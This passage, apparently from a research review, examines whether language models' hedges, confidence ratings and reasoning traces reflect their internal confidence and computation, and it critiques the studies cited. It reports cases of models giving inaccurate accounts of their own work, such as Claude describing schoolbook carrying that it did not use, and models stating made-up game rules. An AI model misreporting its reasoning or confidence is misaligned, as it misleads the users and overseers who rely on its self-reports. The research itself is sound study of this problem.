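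Methods designed for factual calibration did not help much, and some made faithfulness worse. The two goals can conflict. If a model always says a bridge opened in 1932, but it opened in 1935, the model should sound doubtful to be factually calibrated and certain to be faithfully calibrated. The goals agree only to the extent that the answers a model gives consistently are the correct ones.

The prompts that worked best drew on metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. Liu and colleagues had a language model write instructions for other models to reflect on their confidence and put it into words. These instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and in 83% of comparisons human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request to express uncertainty. Other groups have fine-tuned models to hedge faithfully or adjusted an internal feature behind hedged wording,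 but a prompt works even on models whose internals outsiders can't access.

The prompts may help a model express a confidence signal that it already has, though telling it that it has excellent self-awareness doesn't create that signal. Or they may just move its wording towards the middle of the scale, where large gaps between decisiveness and confidence are rare. Suppose a model holds one claim with a confidence of 0.9 and another with 0.7, and states both without hedging. Its average faithfulness is 0.8. If it instead says there is "a very good chance" that each is true, at a decisiveness of 0.8, the average rises to 0.9, but a reader still can't tell which claim the model is less confident in.

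### Hedges with a meaning of their own

A model might also use hedges consistently but not as people do. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9, and at no other time, a reader could learn what the word meant. Like the overconfident oceanographer's percentages, its hedges would mislead only people who took them literally. Liu and Cohan looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 11 datasets.

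A hedge's marker internal confidence is the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model uses that hedge. If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its marker internal confidence is 0.7. This is calculated separately for each model and dataset, and the absence of any hedge is treated as one more marker. The models were told to answer in a sentence or two and to hedge when unsure, with no more than one hedge per sentence. The results therefore show how these models hedge when told to, but little about how they hedge in long explanations.

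Within a dataset, a model's hedging words indicate its confidence fairly well. If you work out what confidence level each hedge corresponds to on one batch of questions and apply those values to another batch from the same dataset, your estimate of the model's confidence in a sentence will be off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. If you apply them to a different dataset, the average error is 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rises from 0.11 to 0.26.

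When Qwen3-32B writes "probably" in answers about little-known people and works, its average confidence is 0.66, compared with 0.96 in answers to science exam questions. For "possibly", the averages are 0.50 and 0.86, so the model is more confident when it writes "possibly" about science than when it writes "probably" about a little-known person or work. The subject is a better guide to the model's confidence than the choice of hedge. This seems to be common, since in 7 of the 13 models the confidence behind a given hedge had a correlation above 0.6 with the model's accuracy across datasets. Gemini-3.1-Pro was an exception, at 0.07.

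Hedges would still be useful if only their order were consistent. "Probably" might mean 0.66 in one place and 0.96 in another, but always rank above "possibly". Liu and Cohan measured this with a rank correlation between pairs of datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most models did well, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.88. But when Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences and ranked only the hedges, its score fell to 0.27. GPT-5 fell from 0.83 to 0.33, and Gemini-3-Flash from 0.76 to 0.03.

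Unhedged sentences can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. If they always rank first and three hedges fall in random order below them, the rank correlation still averages 0.6. So the first set of scores showed mainly that models are surer when they don't hedge. That can help a reader choose which sentences to check, but it gives little reason to read "likely" differently from "presumably". The correlation fell in 11 of the 13 models. It barely changed in Qwen3-1.7B and rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in Llama-3.3-70B, so a stable order among hedges is possible.

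Liu and Cohan's text is in places firmer or tidier than their tables. They write that the spread of confidence among a model's hedges, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, runs from 0.17 to 0.29, but in their table it falls to 0.08 for the two Gemini 3 models. They write that larger models in each family are consistently more stable, but GPT-5's error across datasets is 0.26, the same as the much smaller GPT-5-Nano's and worse than GPT-5-Mini's 0.19. They also once describe confidence as the fraction of contradictory responses, though their formula correctly uses 1 minus that fraction. These discrepancies don't overturn the finding about rank order. The lower spread makes their case that models barely distinguish between hedges look stronger, but their claim about model size should be weaker.

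One reason to be careful with the small spread is that a model that nearly always repeats its answers has little uncertainty, so its confidence can't vary much between hedges. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranges from 0 to 1 within each dataset, but one sentence at each end is enough to produce that range.

The other is that they compare each new answer with the whole sentence, including the hedge, and a hedged sentence is hard to contradict. "It might be 1932" is compatible with "it might be 1935". In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B writes that it is uncertain whether Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and the sentence receives a confidence of 1.00. Presumably the new answers were just as uncertain, so they were consistent with the sentence even though the model had no firm view. If this happens often, hedged sentences will score too high and the hedges will look more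 alike than they are. *MetaFaith* avoids the problem by extracting the claim without its hedge first.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four of the models, and the spread among hedges shrank in all four, falling from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt came from the family that had raised faithfulness scores in *MetaFaith*, where decisiveness followed human ratings. Hedges can evidently agree better with human readers while being harder to tell apart by the confidence behind them, as in the example of the two claims that both got "a very good chance".

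### Reasoning models

A reasoning trace often runs to thousands of words, with many second attempts and remarks such as "wait, but maybe". Readers may take these as showing how sure the model is at each point. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on seven open models from 2024 and 2025, including some without reasoning training for comparison. They split each trace into steps and compared how decisive each step sounded with how confident the model was in it.

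Gani and colleagues estimate a model's confidence in a step by keeping the trace up to that step, having the model continue from there ten times, and counting how many continuations agree with the original step. Resampling whole traces wouldn't work, because the model may take a different route each time and leave nothing to compare. The sampling takes a lot of compute, so they apply it to at most 20 steps per trace.

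They also use two other estimates. DeepConf looks at the five most likely tokens at each point in the text and gives a high value when one is far more likely than the rest. Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote with its internal activations, which indicate how each step relates to the one before. It then averages the result with the running estimate from earlier steps, giving the new result a weight of 40% and the running estimate 60%, so low confidence in an early step also lowers the estimates for later steps.

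One of the hardest tests was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, got 6.3% of the questions right. Its traces had an average decisiveness of 0.680, about the same as the word "probably". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it got 62.8% right with a decisiveness of 0.834. Its accuracy on the exam was therefore about a tenth of its accuracy on AIME, but its decisiveness was only about 18% lower.

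This is alarming for anyone who relies on the tone of a trace, but it is not in itself a failure of faithfulness. The three estimates of the model's confidence on the exam were 0.653, 0.714 and 0.726, so on average its words matched its confidence, and both were far too high. The comparison with accuracy is also rough, because decisiveness is an average over all the steps of a trace, while accuracy concerns only the final answer. A trace can contain forty sound steps, all stated with justified certainty, and one mistake that makes the final answer wrong.

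Reasoning training did not make wording more faithful to the models' confidence. Gani and colleagues compared ordinary versions of two small models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table below shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Its last two columns give a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model uses.

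| Model | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | DeepConf confidence | Faithfulness (RCC) | Faithfulness (DeepConf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.642 | 0.682 |

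The reasoning versions' outputs contained far more hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction. In the Llama model, both estimates of confidence rose slightly while the language became much more doubtful. In the Qwen model, DeepConf fell by only 0.09, while decisiveness fell by 0.375. If these estimates are reliable, most of the added signs of struggle did not come from added doubt.

Part of the gap may come from how the evaluator scores a trace. Its instructions include sample sentences with scores, and one sample that consists entirely of questions gets 0.011. A step such as "What if *n* is even?" would presumably also score close to zero, although it expresses no doubt and only introduces a case to check. Traces contain many more such questions than short answers do. The samples also include scores for "probably" and "about even", which helps explain why Gani and colleagues' evaluator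 agreed so closely with human ratings of hedges in short answers, with a correlation of 0.884. On longer texts the correlation was 0.629.

Other kinds of training can bring a model's wording and confidence closer together. DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B share a base model but had different reasoning training. On Humanity's Last Exam, with confidence measured by DeepConf, Qwen3-8B scored 0.546 for faithfulness and DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 0.785. DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording was more decisive and its confidence was lower, so the two matched more closely. Its higher score does not indicate greater caution. The full-size DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the traces used to train it, was more cautious and more often right, but scored lower, at 0.736.

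Metacognitive prompts, which had worked on ordinary models, left average faithfulness roughly unchanged, although accuracy often improved. With a prompt that listed 17 hedges and a number for each, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 62.8% to 77.2%, while its faithfulness scores changed by at most 0.01.

### When the estimates disagree

All of these verdicts depend on a good estimate of the model's confidence, and the three estimates often disagree about the same text. In one trace, QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier legal holding. It wavered, said it was uncertain and correctly answered no. Its average decisiveness was 0.565. DeepConf put its confidence at 0.676, RCC at 0.726 and sampling at 0.880, which gave faithfulness scores of 0.870, 0.747 and 0.615 respectively, so the same words were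 fairly faithful or rather unfaithful depending on the estimate. The scores are lower than the averages alone would give because a step that sounds too sure does not cancel out one that sounds too doubtful.

The ranking of models also depends on the confidence measure. Averaged over the five datasets, DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful than QwQ-32B according to RCC (0.771 against 0.734) and DeepConf (0.784 against 0.759), but less faithful according to sampling (0.660 against 0.674). The direction of the error varies too, since 65% of traces sounded less sure than the model was and 27% sounded surer according to RCC, while the split was almost even according to sampling.

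Some of this depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 96% and the next four 1% each. Most people would call that confident, but DeepConf's value is 0.46. If the next four have 0.01% each, the value is 0.92. Gani and colleagues divided the raw numbers by 8 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, which suited the range they saw in early tests. Dividing by 10 would have given 0.37 and 0.74 and changed every faithfulness score, even with the models' text unchanged. Subtracting such a number from a human rating of "probably" assumes that 0.7 means the same thing on both scales, which nobody has shown.

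But scale cannot explain all of the difference, because rank correlations ignore scale and they differ too. Across traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.631 with DeepConf and only 0.104 with sampling. The higher correlation may be partly superficial, because DeepConf uses the probabilities of the same words whose tone the evaluator scores. A sentence that begins "wait, but maybe" can continue in many ways however well the model understands the problem. Sampling can give a short mistake more confidence than a long correct argument, because the long argument has more places where samples can diverge. In one story puzzle, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where Charles, who did not see her do it, will look. QwQ-32B wrongly chose the cockpit in three short steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to reach the right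 answer, with a sampling confidence of 0.535.

How a study measures confidence can also partly determine its result. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that other estimates of confidence matched the decisiveness of the wording poorly, so they left them out of their main tests. Choosing the estimate that agrees best with the wording tends to make models look more faithful, so this choice, if anything, favored the models that failed.

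A low faithfulness score therefore supports only a narrow claim, for example that QwQ-32B's wording fits poorly with how repeatable its steps are. It doesn't establish that a model is misreporting its confidence, because the estimate may have missed that confidence, the two scales may not line up, or the model may have no single level of confidence to report. A broader conclusion needs several estimates to agree, and it is safer when it concerns a large change in the same model than when it concerns the level of a score. The ranking of DeepSeek-R1-8B above QwQ-32B doesn't meet that standard, but the loss of faithfulness after reasoning training does, in two small models and on two estimates. Gani and colleagues did not report sampling for that comparison, however.

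## What inside a model produces an expression of doubt?

A model's hedges can match its confidence without depending on it. If a model hedges more about obscure people and also answers questions about them less consistently, it will get a good faithfulness score even if it hedges in response to the topic rather than its own confidence. Repeated sampling can't rule this out, because it only compares texts. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the ones that drive the hedging, change them and see whether the wording changes.

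### A direction for doubtful wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did this with short factual questions. They compared verbal uncertainty, which is how doubtful an answer sounds, with semantic uncertainty, which is how widely a model's possible answers differ in meaning. To estimate semantic uncertainty, they sampled several answers to a question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy of the groups,

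*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each group. Suppose six out of ten answers say that a bridge opened in 1932. If the other four all say 1935, *H* is 0.67. If they name four different years, *H* is 1.23, although the share of answers that agree with 1932 is the same. If all ten agree, *H* is 0, however doubtful they sound.

At each layer of the network, a model's activations form a long list of numbers. Ji and colleagues averaged these lists separately for questions the model had answered doubtfully and questions it had answered assertively, then subtracted the assertive average from the doubtful one. The result was a direction, a fixed set of changes that moves the activations from the assertive state towards the doubtful one. The researchers used the activations at the last token of the question, so the two states already differed before the model began its answer.

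Adding the direction to the activations made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. This worked in three small models, and a direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. These results show that the direction is enough to change the wording, though other internal features could change it too.

The doubt expressed in the wording was only moderately correlated with semantic uncertainty. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one dataset, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. The lowest figure is partly an artefact, because the model declined to answer 43% of the questions in that dataset. Ten refusals all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is 0, even though their wording expresses very strong doubt.

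Ji and colleagues then used the direction to correct the wording. When a model's semantic uncertainty exceeded its verbal uncertainty, they added the direction in proportion to the gap. The table shows averages over the three datasets before and after this change. A confident error is a wrong answer stated with little doubt.

| Model | Correlation | Confident errors | Refusals | Correct answers |
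|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Ji and colleagues wanted nuanced hedges instead of blanket refusals, but much of the improvement came from refusals. On the dataset where Mistral-7B improved most, confident errors fell from 58.2% to 26.7% of responses, while refusals rose from 15.4% to 43.6%. Only 5.8% of responses were now hedged wrong answers. The direction may therefore control refusal as much as hedging.

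Some of the effect also came simply from disturbing the model. When Ji and colleagues added random directions to Llama-3.1-8B instead, confident errors on the easiest dataset fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. On a harder dataset, the real direction cut them from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random ones cut them only to 35.2%.

The experiment suggests that how doubtful a model sounds is partly separate from how much its answers vary. A developer could make every answer sound more doubtful without changing the information stored in the model.

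### "I don't know" as the default

Whether a model says it doesn't know something can depend on whether it recognizes a name. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit, or set of connected internal features, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The circuit is active by default and makes the model write that it doesn't have enough information to answer. If a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, another feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate that feature, so the model declines.

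When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude wrote quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The model can make the same kind of mistake without interference when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Whether it admits ignorance depends on whether the name is familiar, but a familiar name is only a rough sign that the model can supply the fact. In Koriat's account, people similarly judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind.

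### How a model rates its own answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that a model mostly computes its confidence rating before it is asked for one. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a question and its own short answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The rating depended heavily on the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the request for a rating.

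In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at that line break for a question with a high rating with those from a question with a low rating. The rating fell, although the text had not changed. In another, they prevented the model from using the question and answer directly when it produced the rating, and this made hardly any difference. The model had evidently done most of the evaluation already.

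The rating also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, whereas the activations after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a "richer" evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the rating was no better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

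### Confidence and commitment

In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked what these ratings predict best. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, either on a ten-step scale of phrases or as a number from 0 to 100. It has not yet been told that it will have to make another decision. Later, the model is shown its answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain, which sends "I don't know" instead.

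Each question therefore has two outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model stood by it. Kumaran calculated an AUROC for each outcome. The main comparison used four models without reasoning traces (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched off) on two multiple-choice datasets, for eight combinations of model and dataset.

Ratings in phrases separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. They were better at predicting whether the model would commit, by 0.13 in the median combination and by up to 0.26. The median gap for numerical ratings was 0.20. Confidence calculated from the token probabilities of the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 and predicted commitment about equally well.

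Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, including Qwen3 235B with reasoning enabled, on four datasets that included Humanity's Last Exam. The ratings predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, by a median of 0.16. Token probabilities are a weaker comparison here because a reasoning model often reaches its answer well before writing it down. In four of the seven combinations where both measures were available, the ratings were better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

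The gap could appear even if the ratings were purely estimates of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%. Its confidence will predict abstention perfectly, but it will predict correctness only as well as the model can judge its answers.

To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder of the phrase ratings still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of the token probabilities that phrase ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that reported confidence contains a component tied to the model's readiness to commit and independent of whether the answer is right.

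This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Kumaran argues that if ratings were just noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. That is true only if the noise is different each time. A model that misjudges an answer when rating it will probably misjudge it in the same way when deciding whether to commit. Someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will report high confidence and then stand by the answer because of the same false belief. With enough such beliefs, the remainder would predict commitment and not correctness, as it did in the experiment.

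In several combinations the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran treats this as evidence against the noisy-estimate account, but firmly held misconceptions could produce it too. Kumaran accepts that the ratings carry some information about correctness and still count as a kind of confidence. Under either interpretation, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

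A model's readiness to commit to an answer seems to form along with the answer. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations right after the answer, before the model had seen the choice between committing and abstaining. The classifiers predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53.

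Kumaran also isolated a direction in the activations specific to reported confidence and not shared with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4's activations towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. In Gemma 3, the directions for reported confidence and token probabilities were too similar to separate, so this result comes from Gemma 4 alone.

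### Listing the other possible answers

An expression of doubt would be more useful if it gave the alternatives. For example, a reader can check both dates in "It probably opened in 1932, but it could have been 1935". In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can summarise the range of answers they would give to a question.

Their score, SelfReflect, measures how well a summary captures the range of a model's answers. The researchers sample 50 answers from the model, then take a further answer and hide one word in it. A second language model predicts the hidden word twice, once given the 50 answers and once given only the summary. If the summary captures the range of answers, the second model should assign each possible word about the same probability both times. The score is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities,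 so lower is better. In 94.2% of cases, good summaries scored better than ones that left out some possibilities or details, and the score's agreement with human raters (0.690) was close to the raters' agreement with one another (0.723).

The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 1,000. The plain answer is a single reply that makes no attempt to list alternatives.

| Model | Plain answer | Asked to list all options | Asked to reason first | Shown 20 of its own answers |
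|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these models to describe their uncertainty gave worse results than not asking. Four models trained to reason did no better. The final version of *SelfReflect*, published in 2026, adds that fine-tuning models for the task also failed.

A plain answer is hard to improve on, because for half of the questions Qwen2.5-72B gave the same answer every time, and a plain answer is then the ideal summary. When the model reasoned first, its summary listed several possible answers on 36% of the questions even though its sampled answers all agreed. A reader would see these alternatives as specific caveats, but they do not reflect any variation in what the model would say.

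When a language model graded the results, the summaries written after reasoning, with their extra options, included the correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for plain answers. But listing more candidates tends to raise that figure even if the model chooses them badly.

Showing a model a sample of its own answers did help, and ten answers were nearly as useful as twenty. The model needs no special access to its own state for this, because it reads the answers as anyone else could. In one comparison, people who summarised Qwen2.5-72B's answers scored 90 and the model scored 88. Generating twenty answers and summarising them took about three times as long as giving a plain answer.

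### Explaining how it got the answer

A model can also be wrong about how it reached an answer. In the same work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic examined how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One internal path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. But when asked how it did this, Claude described the method children learn at school. The blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes the beginning of its reply: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1".

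Claude's explanation contains no hedge or caveat. Its instructions for adding two numbers are correct, and Claude could probably apply them to other sums if it wrote out the steps. The only error is that they don't describe what the model had just done. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it internally. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would give an agent credit for a stated procedure only if the agent had used it, and Claude had not.

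Anthropic's method reveals only part of a model's computation, so it gives stronger evidence for the two paths it found than for the absence of others. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* provides independent evidence that models do arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. It describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by representing them as positions on circles.

Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on tasks whose rules the researchers knew and the models had to learn. The models were trained to do the tasks in a single forward pass (one run through the network, with no written working). The researchers then asked the models to justify their answers and, in most tasks, to state the rules.

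One of the tasks was an invented board game in which two players each move one piece, one square at a time, on a 4×4 grid. A piece can capture the other only when moving from certain "hot" squares. As training went on, the models chose better moves, but their explanations did not improve. The explanations typically contained made-up rules, such as one requiring the square between the two pieces to be hot. On the simplest task, sorting numbers in increasing order, the explanations often gave the right rule, though they sometimes described the sorting as alphabetical.

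Even a correct explanation could be a guess. In another task, the models had to look up two numbers, add them and find the colour for the total, without being told to add. After training, they often explained this correctly, but Ryd and colleagues found that they had guessed "addition" about as often before training. If a model can produce an explanation equally well without having learned the task, the explanation is not evidence that the model has examined its own computation.

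The board game also produced the clearest case of an uninformative admission of ignorance. Before training, both models said they didn't know the rules. Ryd and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning, this time letting them reason in writing before each move. Both learned to play. Llama began to state rules, but they were wrong. Gpt-oss-20b kept saying it didn't know the rules, even in its reasoning.

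Gpt-oss-20b said "I don't know" both when it could not play the game and when it could, so the admission was almost no evidence of whether it could play (a likelihood ratio of about 1). It may still have been accurate about the rules, which the model could not state. Llama honestly admitted ignorance at first but stopped as it got better at the game. Ryd and colleagues scored whether explanations were correct, not whether they were hedged, so we don't know how many of the invented rules came with a caveat, though the one they quote did not.

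The models may have had no rules to report. Under perfect play the game has only 480 positions, so a model could learn a good move for each without representing the rule behind it. Ryd and colleagues point out that the models' training was narrow and that the models often did worse when a task changed slightly. Longer training on chess also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so it is hard to tell a lack of self-knowledge from a general loss of fluency. Larger models with broader training may do better.

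### Evidence of some access

Other experiments have found that models can report some facts about themselves. Ryd and colleagues cite work in which models could report whether training had made them behave differently in response to a hidden trigger, and other work in which models trained to estimate house prices could report how much weight they had learned to give each factor. Models can probably also detect when researchers insert an artificial pattern into their activations. Kumaran and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on this, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), as evidence of "some degree of introspective awareness".

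These reports concern a single property, such as a weight or the presence of a trigger. To explain how it chose a move in the board game, the model would have to report several steps in the right order. A model could therefore be fairly reliable when it says that something is wrong with an answer but unreliable when it explains how it reached that answer.

Models also appear to have more information about their errors than they express in words. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) finds that the activations right after the answer, which Kumaran and colleagues had linked to confidence ratings, predict which mistakes a model will be able to correct, whereas none of the signals in its outward behaviour do. A separate evaluation is useful because the process that chose an answer tends to favour it, and so is poor at detecting that it is wrong.

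More recent work by Anthropic may help explain why models can report some internal states and not others. Anthropic presents evidence that Claude has developed a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that play a special role in its processing. It compares them to the brain activity that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning. If the comparison holds, the paths that add 36 and 59 may lie outside this set, in which case Claude would have to explain its arithmetic from what it has read about how people add.

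## Does hesitation in a reasoning trace predict a wrong answer?

Most users can't examine a model's activations, but they can often read its reasoning trace or a summary of it. If wrong answers tend to follow traces full of "maybe" and "let me try again", those words are a useful warning whether or not the model was in any sense unsure. Hesitation can then be judged the way a medical test is, by its likelihood ratio.

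### Words that appear before wrong answers

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two reasoning models from early 2025. Both models answered 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They got about 70% of the mathematics problems and about 9% of the exam questions right.

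The researchers tested whether the length, emotional tone and wording of each trace predicted errors. To measure tone, another language model scored the most positive and most negative moments in the trace and noted which came first. Length and tone predicted errors on Omni-MATH but not on the exam. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by about 6% for every extra 1,000 words from DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude, and it was highest when the tone became slightly more positive over the trace.

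Single words were better predictors. For each word, the table shows the models' accuracy when it appeared in the trace, as a fraction of their average accuracy on the same benchmark.

| Word in trace | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, exam | Claude, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
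| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| however | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" while working on a mathematics problem, its accuracy was about 30% instead of 72.5%. The exam figures are much less certain, with margins of error between 0.15 and 0.32, because the models got so few of those questions right. The researchers' list of words that consistently went with lower accuracy does not include "wait" or "maybe", and no word reliably went with higher accuracy.

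The share of sentences that contained a hedge was a weaker sign. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.04 for Claude on the exam, which could be due to chance. The list of hedges may partly explain these weak correlations, since it includes "would", "almost" and "essentially", which mathematicians use even when they have no doubt.

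Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tried a simple rule that flags an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. On Omni-MATH, the rule flagged 61% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2. On the exam, it flagged 66% of wrong answers and 44% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.5.

The usefulness of a flag such as "stuck" or "guess" depends on how often the model is wrong overall. About 29% of the Omni-MATH answers were wrong. At these rates, a flag raises the chance that an answer is wrong to 45%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 19%. On the exam, where 91% of answers were wrong, a flag raises the chance to 94% and its absence lowers it only to 86%, so a reader who trusted the unflagged answers would still be misled most of the time.

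The rule did much better than the models' stated confidence, but the comparison isn't quite fair. To turn stated confidence into a verdict, the researchers accepted each answer at random, with a probability equal to its stated confidence. An answer given with 95% confidence then passes 19 times in 20 and one given with 85% passes 17 times in 20, so most of whatever information the difference in confidence carries is lost. They also seem to have chosen the rule's words using all the traces, including those they later tested it on, which would make the rule look better than it is.

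### Counting hedges and checks

A fixed word list suits some models better than others. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, build a separate list for each model, and they count signs of checking as well as hedges, on the idea that a "maybe" matters less if the model goes on to check the point. Their method works as follows:

1. Four language models each list 50 words that people use when unsure and 50 that people use while testing an answer. Each model does this five times. A word survives if it appears in at least three of the five runs for at least three of the four models.
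2. A program converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. The researchers drop outliers and keep the ten words nearest the centre of each group, such as "possibly" and "maybe" for hedging, and "check" and "verifying" for checking.
3. They collect 90 traces from the model under test, without marking the answers, and pull out every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine of them.
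4. A phrase joins the model's checking list if its embedding is clearly closer to the checking centre than to the hedging centre, and the hedging list if the reverse is true. They discard the rest.
5. In each new trace, they count the hedges, *h*, and the signs of checking, *v*, and calculate the hedge-to-verify ratio, *h*/(*v* + 1).

The ratio is the number of hedges divided by one more than the number of checks. A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, and with five checks the ratio drops to 1. Adding one to the number of checks prevents division by zero when a trace has none.

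The full SELFDOUBT score also uses the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model's ratio averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A trace with a ratio of 1 is one standard deviation better than average, which adds 1 to the score. If the model states 85% confidence in that answer, one standard deviation below its average, that subtracts 1 and the total is 0.

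Pandey and colleagues describe the word lists as free of manual curation, but they chose the cut-offs in step 4 for each model by inspecting the results. When they scaled the cut-offs by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the AUROC of the ratio alone varied by 0.126, while that of the full score varied by only 0.025.

They tested the method on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, computed here from ten answers per question. The table gives the average AUROCs.

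| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.790 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 |

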